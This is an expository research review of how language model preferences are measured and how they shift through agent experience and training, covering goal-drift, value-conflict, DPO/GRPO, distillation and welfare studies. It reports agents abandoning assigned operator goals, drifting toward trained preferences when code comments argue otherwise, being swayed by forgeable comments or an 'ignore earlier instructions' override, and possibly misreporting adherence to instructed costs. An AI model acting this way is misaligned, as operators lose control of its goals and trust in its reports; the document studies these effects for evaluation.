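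The original study measured only what agents said and wrote. The researchers suggest that disaffected agents might shirk or sabotage their work, but they left that for later experiments. A suitable measure comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. Offering the same choices to agents after easy work and after repeated rejection would show whether the experience changed what they do.

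### Agents that stop pursuing an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from an objective it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) studied it by having agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that pushed it toward the other goal without ordering it to switch.

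The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

$$GD=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested according to its goal in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the share in the run with pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift score is 0.2. Without the baseline, an agent that invests badly from the start would seem to have drifted.

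Setting negative differences to zero biases the score upward. If pressure had no effect and the two shares differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the difference, the average score would be about 0.04 instead of zero. This bias is too small to explain the main results, but it matters for claims that every model drifts slightly.

With instructions that simply stated the goal, the scores were 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. More emphatic instructions, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal, reduced the drift significantly in every case. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

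In a second test, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then switch to another, such as pursuing profits until the fund reached a certain size and then minimizing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more agents failed to switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, but when the first phase lasted 64 steps, the longest tested, it failed to sell many of the old ones. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, so a test that recorded only new purchases would have missed much of the drift.

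To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token. They found much less drift in nearly all cases, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they filled the first phase with examples of the agent responding in nonsense, the agents became more likely to fail afterwards. Erasing the record but keeping the portfolio removed the trend toward more drift. These results suggest that the agents were imitating their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations in the nonsense test weren't statistically significant. If so, an agent may keep buying profitable stocks out of habit, without having come to value profit more.

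Menon and colleagues put newer models under the same pressure and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning continued in the same direction. Across all the tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the assigned goal. A test that begins with an empty record can therefore mislead evaluators about how a model will behave when it inherits another agent's record.

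Part of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini left some of the inherited stocks unsold until it was told explicitly that the budget included current holdings. A model's general tendency to obey its operator was a poor predictor of whether it would pick up another model's drift. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following the operator's goal when a user directly contradicted that goal, but it still picked up GPT-4o-mini's drift.

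### When the instructions conflict with the model's values

Some apparent drift may be a return to preferences that the model had all along. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in random order, along with a standing instruction that favored one value over another. For example, one instruction required the agent to skip a security check to save time, and its counterpart required the check. The researchers tested each instruction with and without code comments that opposed it, which made four experiments for each pair of values, and ran each experiment ten times per model.

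The agents drifted more in one direction than the other. When GPT-5 mini was told to favor efficiency and the comments argued for security, it violated the instruction in no runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth request. When it was told to favor security and the comments argued for efficiency, it drifted little. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned an instruction to export identifiable user data when comments argued for privacy, but they almost never abandoned an instruction to protect privacy. In Grok Code Fast 1's privacy tests, by contrast, the only deliberate violations a model judge found were toward exporting the data.

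One would expect these patterns if a model's values stayed the same while its instructions gradually lost influence. An evaluator who saw only the rising violation rate might conclude that GPT-5 mini was coming to care more about security, when it was probably acting more and more on a preference it already had from training. Running the test in both directions distinguishes this from a general decline in obedience, which would raise violations in both directions.

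The comparison is fair only if the comments on each side were equally persuasive. Some of the privacy comments cited regulators, fines and legal orders, while an example from the other side was only a complaint about lost accuracy. The lopsided results could therefore reflect stronger arguments as well as stronger values. A sensible engineer would take a legal order more seriously, and might be right to stop following the original instruction. But a comment in a file is easy to forge, and Saebo and colleagues warn that someone able to edit the code could invent a security concern to make an agent ignore its operator.

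Some violations were not deliberate. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 were told to put passwords directly in the code, but they increasingly broke this instruction even in runs with no comments against it. The model judge found no sign that they intended to, so they may have lost track of the instruction. Without these runs for comparison, the lapses would have looked like an effect of persuasion.

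### Whether drift levels off

If every additional message moved an agent a little further, long sessions would eventually become unusable. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that the movement stops. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B rewrite a passage under fixed rules while a user pressed for a looser style, and also had the models play customers with fixed goals. At each turn $t$, they compared the probabilities that the tested model gave to possible next words with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1:

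$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

where $q_t(y)$ is the tested model's probability for continuation $y$ and $p_t(y)$ is the reference model's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they disagree more.

In their simplified model, the change from one turn to the next depends on the current divergence:

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+a+bD_t+\eta_t$$

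The constant $a$ is the push away from the reference, $b$ is a restoring force if negative, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The divergence stops changing on average when $a+bD=0$, or $D^*=-a/b$.

Suppose $a$ is 4, $b$ is −0.4 and the divergence starts at zero. Without noise, it rises to 4, then 6.4, 7.8, 8.7 and 9.2, and approaches 10. Each turn adds 4 units and removes 40% of the current divergence, so growth slows as the divergence nears 10, where the two amounts are equal. If a reminder of the original goal removes 1 more unit each turn, the limit falls to $(4-1)/0.4=7.5$, so regular reminders reduce the drift but don't eliminate it.

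In the experiments, the divergence fluctuated around a level that depended on the model, instead of continuing to grow. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the simulated customers' average divergence by 6% to 12%. A model judge's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals rose by 16% to 27%.

The evidence for a restoring force is weaker than the evidence that divergence stayed bounded. If each turn's divergence were an independent random number with a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted $b$ would be close to −1. For Llama 3.1 70B, the fitted values were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them, about what noise around a constant level would produce, with no gradual drift for a restoring force to counter.

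Other fitted values don't support the theory either. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, $b$ was −2.44. The equation would then turn a deviation of 1 from the equilibrium into −1.44 on the next turn, then 2.07 and −2.99, so the divergence would swing more and more widely instead of settling. The rewriting task, with only eight turns, probably gives too little data to fit the equation. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B also rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues describe the shift as consistently downward.

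GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model under test. If the conversation influenced both models in the same way, the divergence between them would stay constant while both drifted. To detect this, a researcher would need a reference that had not read the conversation, such as the tested model's answers in a fresh session.

These findings are compatible with the experiments on beliefs and goals. GPT-5 mini's violations also leveled off, but at 100%. What an agent says may stop changing early while its behavior continues to change, as happened in the persuasion trials. An evaluator should therefore measure how high the plateau is and how long the agent takes to reach it, and should run the test for as long as the agent will work in practice.

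### A protocol for measuring the effect of experience

The following procedure uses what worked in these studies and avoids most of their ambiguities.

1. Choose the questions and the main measure before the test. Put the questions to many fresh copies, in both orders and several wordings, and do this again on another day. The difference between the two baselines shows how much the answers vary without any experience.
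2. Assign copies at random to the experience of interest, to neutral work of the same length, or to no work. If the experience involves an argument, give another group the opposite argument. If it involves a hardship, vary the length of the work separately from the treatment.
3. Measure at several points, using different copies for each. Include some that go on to an unrelated task before they answer, to see whether the change lasts.
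4. Add a choice with consequences inside the task, such as which tool to call or which job to do next. Record it automatically where possible. Saebo and colleagues found a simple search of the code more reliable than a model judge, and a judge's earlier verdicts can also bias its later ones.
5. Repeat the baseline with fresh copies at the end. If it has moved, the company may have changed the software behind the model during the experiment.

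Suppose that 70% of the agents choose option A with no work, 68% after neutral work and 55% after repeated rejection, with 200 agents in each group. The relevant comparison is between 68% and 55%. The 13-point difference is 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In log-odds, the preference for A falls from 0.75 to 0.20. With 50 agents in each group, the same difference would be only 1.3 times its standard error and the test inconclusive.

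Stored notes should be tested separately, because they can carry a change in preferences into sessions that seem to start fresh. Some new copies of the agent should receive notes from agents that had the experience, and others should receive notes from the control agents, an irrelevant note of similar length, or no note. Another group can receive the experienced agents' notes cut down to the task instructions. If the shift disappears in that group and the agents work equally well, the operator can filter the notes this way.

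*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) shows why the comparison with an irrelevant memory matters. The study added a fact about the user to an agent's memory and recorded the political balance of the first three sources the agent cited. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the balance to the right by 0.12 points, about the same as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The effect was largest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 0.24 points. A memory that the user was a Democrat moved the balance to the left by 0.035 points compared with no memory, which was not statistically significant. But compared with an irrelevant memory, the shift was 0.05 points and clearly different from zero.

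## Tracking preferences through training

Training changes the model itself, unlike experience within a session, so every copy of the trained model starts with the new preference. Developers can save a version of the model, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. Asking each checkpoint the same questions shows when a preference appeared and which stage of training produced it.

### How each stage can change a preference

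Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. The model also learns any opinions in those answers, even if the developer chose the examples to teach something else.

Next, the model learns from comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model for this, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage as the baseline. If both answers express the same values, training on the comparison has little direct effect on the model's values.

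Many developers end training with reinforcement learning on tasks. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the score counts only success at the task, training does nothing to preserve the qualities it leaves out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends teaching taste and safety before this stage, because the model may otherwise lose its politeness or a safeguard in exchange for a slightly higher completion rate. The guide doesn't measure this effect.

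### Measuring the size and timing of a change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested checkpoints saved during training. The test had 550 questions that call for a judgment, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each checkpoint answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

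Let $v_t(s)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$. The drift magnitude between two checkpoints is

$$M_s=v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s)$$

The drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.45 over 6,000 steps and comes within the peak's confidence interval after 600 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.15 and the drift time is 0.1.

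The magnitude compares only the start and end of a stage, so it misses a stance that rises and falls back. The drift time means little when the stance has hardly changed. In one run, opposition to climate action changed by 0.00 but had a drift time of 1.00.

Researchers can test a model's values before imitation training by using written answers instead of multiple-choice questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that three base models picked the first option on about 95% or more of the multiple-choice questions in every set. The models hadn't yet learned the answer format, so these choices weren't evidence of their values.

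### Imitation had the clearest effect

Bhatia and colleagues compared two popular imitation datasets, neither of which aims to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks. Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 0.01 and the support share by 0.15.

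The datasets lean the same way. Among examples related to the test questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals, so some of the model's neutrality may be a learned habit of declining to answer.

The researchers then trained these models on two common comparison datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and report little or no further drift, which is true of many of the results but not all. On UltraFeedback, the largest shifts were 0.13 for abortion, 0.18 for immigration and 0.27 for climate change. The climate change shift came from simple preference optimization (SimPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't use a frozen copy of the model.

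They attribute the generally small shifts to the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets, which usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answers in the other. The table shows how far the WildChat-trained Llama model moved toward the preferred stance.

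| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO moved the model a long way when the data contained a clear contrast. On abortion, it shifted the model almost completely to opposition, although Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO moves a model only partway toward a stance that was rare after imitation.

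PPO hardly changed this model's preferences, probably because of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A weaker penalty allowed more drift. PPO seems to have shifted the preferences of models trained on Alpaca, raising opposition to climate action by 0.42. However, the paper reports identical magnitudes for two different Alpaca-trained models, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

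### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

Liu and colleagues controlled the balance of opinion in the training data. They took US survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale, comparing Democrats with Republicans, people with more education with people with less, or evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B on paraphrases of half the questions and kept the other half for testing. They varied the share $p$ of training examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, giving 11 mixtures.

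Each model followed five paths: imitation alone, or imitation followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In the main experiment, only the final stage used the mixture under test, and earlier stages used balanced data. The agreement score is

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data:

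$$\mathrm{Amp}(p)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

After imitation on data that were 60% Democratic, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.72, so its amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic data, agreement was 0.26 and amplification was 0.14. A model can clearly favor one party's answers even when its amplification is negative. On the path that ended with DPO and then GRPO, data that were 80% Democratic gave an agreement of 0.74 and an amplification of −0.06.

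In another experiment, the researchers started from 11 versions of each model, ranging from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, and looked for a final mixture that would bring agreement back to 0.5. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points over the three models and three pairs of groups, and the number of the 33 starting versions that no final mixture could neutralize.

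| Path | Amplification, questions covered in training | Amplification, other questions | Versions that stayed partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| Imitation, DPO | 17 | −7 | at most 6 |
| Imitation, GRPO | 9 | −8 | at most 6 |
| Imitation, DPO, GRPO | 4 | −10 | 17 |
| Imitation, GRPO, DPO | 13 | −9 | 10 |

For the imitation path, the last column refers to a second round of imitation. The path that amplified preferences the least also failed most often to remove an existing one, so a developer can't judge one property by the other.

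Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only a model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer to every question with 60% probability would have an agreement score of 1. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full probabilities and found less amplification on every path, though some remained. But their alternative score has a similar problem. If Democrats split 55–45 on a question and Republicans 45–55, a model that splits 60–40 also scores 1. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, amplification mostly disappeared.

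It is also doubtful how far these models learned values. When the researchers reversed the order of the options at test time, the effect of the mixture reversed in most cases, so more Democratic training data led to fewer Democratic answers. In training, each answer had always appeared under the same number, and the models seem to have learned which numbers to pick. A preference for the content of the answers would not have reversed with their order. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how training stages instill and preserve answers than of how they shape values.

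### Overwriting a preference or adding to it

A second round of imitation training on a nearly balanced mixture neutralized the preference in every starting version of the model. DPO on balanced data left models close to their initial preferences, and neutralizing stronger preferences with DPO required a larger majority of opposing data.

The formulas that the two methods optimize explain this. Suppose that a share $p$ of the examples favors answer A over answer B. If training runs to completion, imitation makes the model's log-odds of choosing A equal to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, whatever they were before. DPO adds to the log-odds that the model already had:

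$$\text{log-odds after}=\text{log-odds before}+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is tied to its frozen copy, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1. With balanced data, the added term is zero. A model that starts with log-odds of −10 becomes indifferent only if 73% of the comparisons favor A. If the model starts indifferent, a 60% majority for A adds about 4 to the log-odds, raising its chance of choosing A to 98%, so DPO can also amplify a small imbalance. Actual training usually stops short of these limits.

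GRPO has a different weakness. It can only reinforce answers that the model still produces. If a model gives the opposing answer 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight samples won't contain it. All eight samples then earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. This probably explains why GRPO worked least well after DPO, which had made the models very confident.

The calculation also reconciles the two studies. When both answers in a comparison take the same stance, DPO favors neither side, much as with balanced data, and leaves the model's values roughly where imitation put them. In the synthetic data of Bhatia and colleagues, every comparison favored the same side, and DPO changed the model's values a lot. Liu and colleagues tested the range in between. Preference optimization on common datasets therefore changes values little mainly because the data only weakly favor one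 side, although PPO's penalty can limit the change even when the data strongly favor one.

Results from a realistic training process are more mixed. Tülu 3, an open model, has public checkpoints from after each stage of its training: imitation, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that behaviors learned in imitation sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in the later stages but generally didn't disappear. The researchers found no simple way to predict which would happen, so a developer has to measure each stage. The GRPO results of Liu and colleagues don't help predict this either, because their training rewarded the opinions themselves rather than success at a task.

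### The same answers with different histories

Two models can give the same answers now and respond very differently to pressure. Liu and colleagues trained 297 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the party questions and pushed each away from the party it favored, in five ways:

- A sentence in the prompt attributed the other party's answer to most people or to researchers, or simply mentioned it.
- An instruction told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give that answer.
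- The researchers added a pattern associated with the other party's answers to the model's internal activity.
- They halved the change that the last training stage had made.
- They trained the model on 40 examples of the other party's answers to different questions.

The flip rate is the share of answers that matched the favored party before the intervention and the other party after it. The table covers models that went through three stages and ended up favoring Democratic answers.

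| Leaning after the first stage | Endorsement | Override | Internal steering | Last stage halved | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14% | 54% | 37% | 8% | 41% |
| Democratic | 2% | 11% | 7% | 6% | 28% |
| Republican | 5% | 6% | 7% | 57% | 83% |

The models that started out Republican resisted prompts just as well as those that had been Democratic throughout, but a little further training reversed most of their answers. Their high flip rate after halving is unsurprising because the later stages created their Democratic preference. The last column is more informative because the 40 examples didn't include the test questions.

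Final agreement ranged from just above 0.6 to 1 in each row, so the rows aren't perfectly matched. Among models that ended up near neutral, which allow a closer comparison, the override flipped 38% of answers if the first stage had also been neutral, but only 1% if it had been Republican and 4% if it had been Democratic. The effects of training history were similar in Qwen and OLMo, except for internal steering.

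An auditor who sees only the final model's ordinary answers can't tell these cases apart. With access to earlier checkpoints, the auditor can see whether a later training stage reversed a preference. Without them, the auditor can test a copy of the model with contrary prompts and a short round of opposing training, and report the flip rates next to the agreement score. The retraining test matters most for models with public weights, because other developers routinely train them further.

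### Transfer to other models

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. To see whether a teacher's preferences pass to its student, Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama-3.1-8B teachers that leaned toward opposite groups. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, none of which asked for opinions. Three smaller models then learned to reproduce the answers.

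On the survey questions covered in the teachers' training, the teachers in a pair differed in agreement by 62.8 percentage points on average. Their students differed in the same direction, but by an average of only 1.5 to 5.6 points. Retraining the larger models with a new random seed typically moved their agreement by 1 to 8 points, so a difference that small in a single pair of students could be due to chance. The averages are more convincing because they cover 45 pairs for each student model.

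Some of this transfer may again involve option numbers. In the common-sense test, which had two numbered options, teachers picked option 1 from 13% to 95% of the time. But students also shifted after learning from lettered answers and from written solutions to mathematics problems, so numbering can't explain all of it. A developer who uses another model's answers as training data should test the student's preferences even if the data look neutral.

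### Training a model toward chosen utilities

Developers can also use training to change a model's preferences deliberately. After measuring the utilities of existing models, Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, randomly selected citizens discuss an issue and vote. In the simulation, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played ten citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from US census data. All ten voted after a discussion of two short comments.

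The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model to match the vote shares by minimizing

$$L=-p\ln P(A)-(1-p)\ln P(B)$$

where $p$ is the share of votes for A, and $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the model's probabilities of answering A and B. The loss is lowest when $P(A)=p$, so a 6–4 vote should teach the model to choose A 60% of the time rather than always. A second term in the training objective preserved the model's general use of language.

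On 3,187 held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7% to 79.6%. Mazeika and colleagues also report less political bias. But the study used only 373 outcomes and 12,745 training questions, so each outcome appeared in about 68 training questions on average. The held-out questions mostly paired familiar outcomes in new ways, so a model could answer them by learning roughly where each outcome ranks. A harder test would leave some outcomes out of training altogether.

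The target is also only one model's simulation of American opinion, and the study didn't compare it with real citizens' votes. It also didn't test whether the new preferences would survive contrary prompts or further training. The first-stage effects that Liu and colleagues found make that test important, because the fine-tuning came late, when the model already had preferences.

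## Using measured preferences to predict actions and assess welfare

A utility scale fitted to a model's choices predicts which of two described outcomes the model will pick. Even if those predictions are accurate, they don't show whether the model would act to bring about the outcome it prefers, which safety researchers want to know, or whether getting that outcome would be good for the model, which welfare researchers want to know.

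### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, work harder for a reward they want, as people usually do. They first fitted a Thurstonian scale to each model's choices in four domains: lives saved in different countries, lives saved in different religious groups, animals saved, and policy proposals. The 28 scales predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and none predicted fewer than 88.9%.

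Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote one entry to win funding for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

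The design produced 8,400 pairs of entries. Excluding ties, the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could vary their effort and that the judges would notice.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Share of pairs won by the first |
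|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The effort instruction lengthened the failure reports by 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two. The confidence interval is consistent with preferred outcomes having a small effect, of up to 3.6 percentage points above an even split, but that is less than a seventh of the effect of asking for more effort. The effect of preferred outcomes was no larger when the outcomes were further apart on the scale or when the models could reason before writing the essays.

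One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. But harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt lowered the quality of the work, which suggests that the models didn't ignore the promises altogether. However, the researchers chose harmful outcomes that the models had probably been trained to oppose, so the models may have reacted to the harmful content without weighing any consequences.

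Alternatively, training may teach models to do each task about equally well, whoever benefits. A professional translator with strong political opinions may do the same. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the measured preferences aren't desires that motivate behavior, and that preferences which look misaligned aren't necessarily a safety concern. The experiment directly supports the narrower conclusion that the utilities don't predict how well these models work.

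Measured preferences may still predict actions that are themselves choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An auditor who finds that a model values some nationalities above others should therefore test how it recommends charities or allocates aid. Checking whether it writes worse essays would probably miss the bias. The auditor would also need to test the specific model, since the seven models didn't include the most capable ones of the time.

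### General principles and particular decisions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited*. They asked each model whether it accepted a general principle, phrasing the question ten ways, and then had it decide particular cases. One question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. The cases for that question put the model in control of a car that could swerve into one person, or into two, to avoid five pedestrians.

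Their measure of deviation is

$$D=|P(A\mid\text{context})-P(A)|$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of general answers that favor principle A, and $P(A\mid\text{context})$ is the share of particular decisions that follow it. If a model accepts the sacrifice in nine of ten paraphrases but swerves in only half of the cases, $D$ is 0.4. The average over 23 questions was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

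These averages are hard to interpret. $D$ can't be negative, so chance variation over ten answers raises it even if the model is perfectly consistent. A model that moves from 100% to 63% has a deviation of 0.37 although it still favors the same principle. In some pairs, the two questions are also about different things. One question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, but in the matching case the model plays "Peter" and picks one of two women. A model could correctly describe how people behave and still choose differently as Peter.

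In another pair, the model is asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes and then has to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". Even an unbiased model has to pick one. Gu and colleagues show that a model's general answers don't reliably predict its particular decisions, but their averages don't measure how often the two conflict.

### Inferring priorities from decisions

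An evaluator can avoid general questions altogether and work out a model's priorities from its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical diagnosis. The model reads a patient's details and decides that the patient has a disease, decides that the patient doesn't, or defers the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimates the probability $p$ that the patient has the disease. The expected cost of each action is then:

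| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ |
| Rule it out | $p\,c_{FN}$ |
| Defer | $c_{\text{defer}}$ |

Here $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed case and $c_{\text{defer}}$ the cost of deferring. The researchers assume that the model chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{-L_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-L_{a'}}}$$

where $L_a$ is the expected cost of that action. This is the Bradley–Terry formula extended to three options, with costs in place of utilities. Fitting it to the recorded decisions gives the ratios of the costs but not their absolute sizes.

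Suppose a model assigns probability $p$ to a patient having a disease, and the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. The action with the lowest expected loss is to rule the disease out when $p$ is below 12.5%, to diagnose it when $p$ is above 50%, and to defer in between. Inferring the model's preferences from its choices requires a separate estimate of $p$, because a model that diagnoses the disease in patients whose true risk is 20% may give extra weight to avoiding missed cases, or it may overestimate the risk.

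The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with the fitted costs. All the models struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions and to adopt different costs when told to.

A failure of the second kind could harm patients without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital tells a model to treat a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the model can't defer, it should diagnose the disease whenever $p$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If its later decisions instead treat a missed case as only four times as bad, it diagnoses only when $p$ exceeds 20%. It then wrongly sends home a patient whose risk is 15%, and may still report that it is following the instruction.

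Yamin and colleagues measure consistency as the share of decisions that are optimal given the model's reported probabilities and fitted costs. A model that always defers could score 100%, since a low enough cost of deferring explains every decision, so it would help to compare each score with that of a model that ignores the patient's details. The method also attributes any gap between the probability a model reports and the one it acts on to the model's preferences. The researchers tried other ways of eliciting probabilities and found no significant change in the results.

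### Why preferences might matter for welfare

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing, gives two main reasons to measure preferences when assessing a model's welfare. First, on most philosophical views, how well a being's life goes depends partly on whether its preferences are satisfied. Second, if a model has pleasant and unpleasant experiences, frustrated preferences are a likely source of the unpleasant ones.

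Both reasons apply only if the preferences are "deeply held" rather than surface patterns. Anthropic checked some of them for consistency across framings, but it didn't test whether the model defends them and acts on them in different contexts. The competition experiment was a test of that kind on other companies' models, and their preferences failed it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model without consciousness could have welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, combine leading theories of belief, desire and pleasure with leading theories of wellbeing to argue that language agents, which are AI systems built around a language model, have wellbeing even if they aren't conscious. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that their arguments have implications even harder to accept than those they attribute to the opposing view, and that welfare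 requires sentience.

Researchers can study welfare-like states without settling this question. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) uses "functional welfare" for a state that responds to how a model is treated and predicts safety-relevant actions. In one of its examples, repeated rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing. A developer would have a reason to track such a state even if it had no moral importance.

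### Which tasks Claude Mythos Preview chooses

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a large test of the model's task preferences. Anthropic assembled 3,600 tasks, of which 3,170 resembled real requests and the rest included harmful requests and tasks that gave the model unusual freedom. The model saw two tasks at a time and completed the one it preferred. Anthropic paired tasks with similar records over 50 rounds and calculated Elo ratings from the results.

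Mythos Preview's lowest-rated tasks involved harassment, sabotage and other harm, as did those of earlier Claude models. Its ratings had the highest correlation with task difficulty of any model tested. Its favorite tasks included ethical dilemmas, inventing languages and questions about AI introspection.

Anthropic repeated the test with five other framings. In one, the model didn't have to complete the task it chose. In another, other agents would complete the tasks it didn't choose. In the other three, Anthropic asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Excluding the "helpful" framing, correlations between framings ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. The model's preferences had a correlation of only 0.48 with its judgments of which tasks were most helpful. In one example, it chose designing an artwork about an animal's senses over designing a cheap water filter, although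 it described the filter as more useful.

The test also gives a reason not to equate preferred tasks with pleasant ones. Anthropic used probes to measure how strongly a model's internal activity represented various emotions just before it began each task. In all four Claude models, higher ratings correlated with higher arousal, meaning more intense emotions of any kind (0.35 to 0.43). Correlations with valence, or how positive the emotions were, ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic cites a correlation between preferences and valence as a reason for slightly more confidence in the model's self-reports, but these figures give little support for that.

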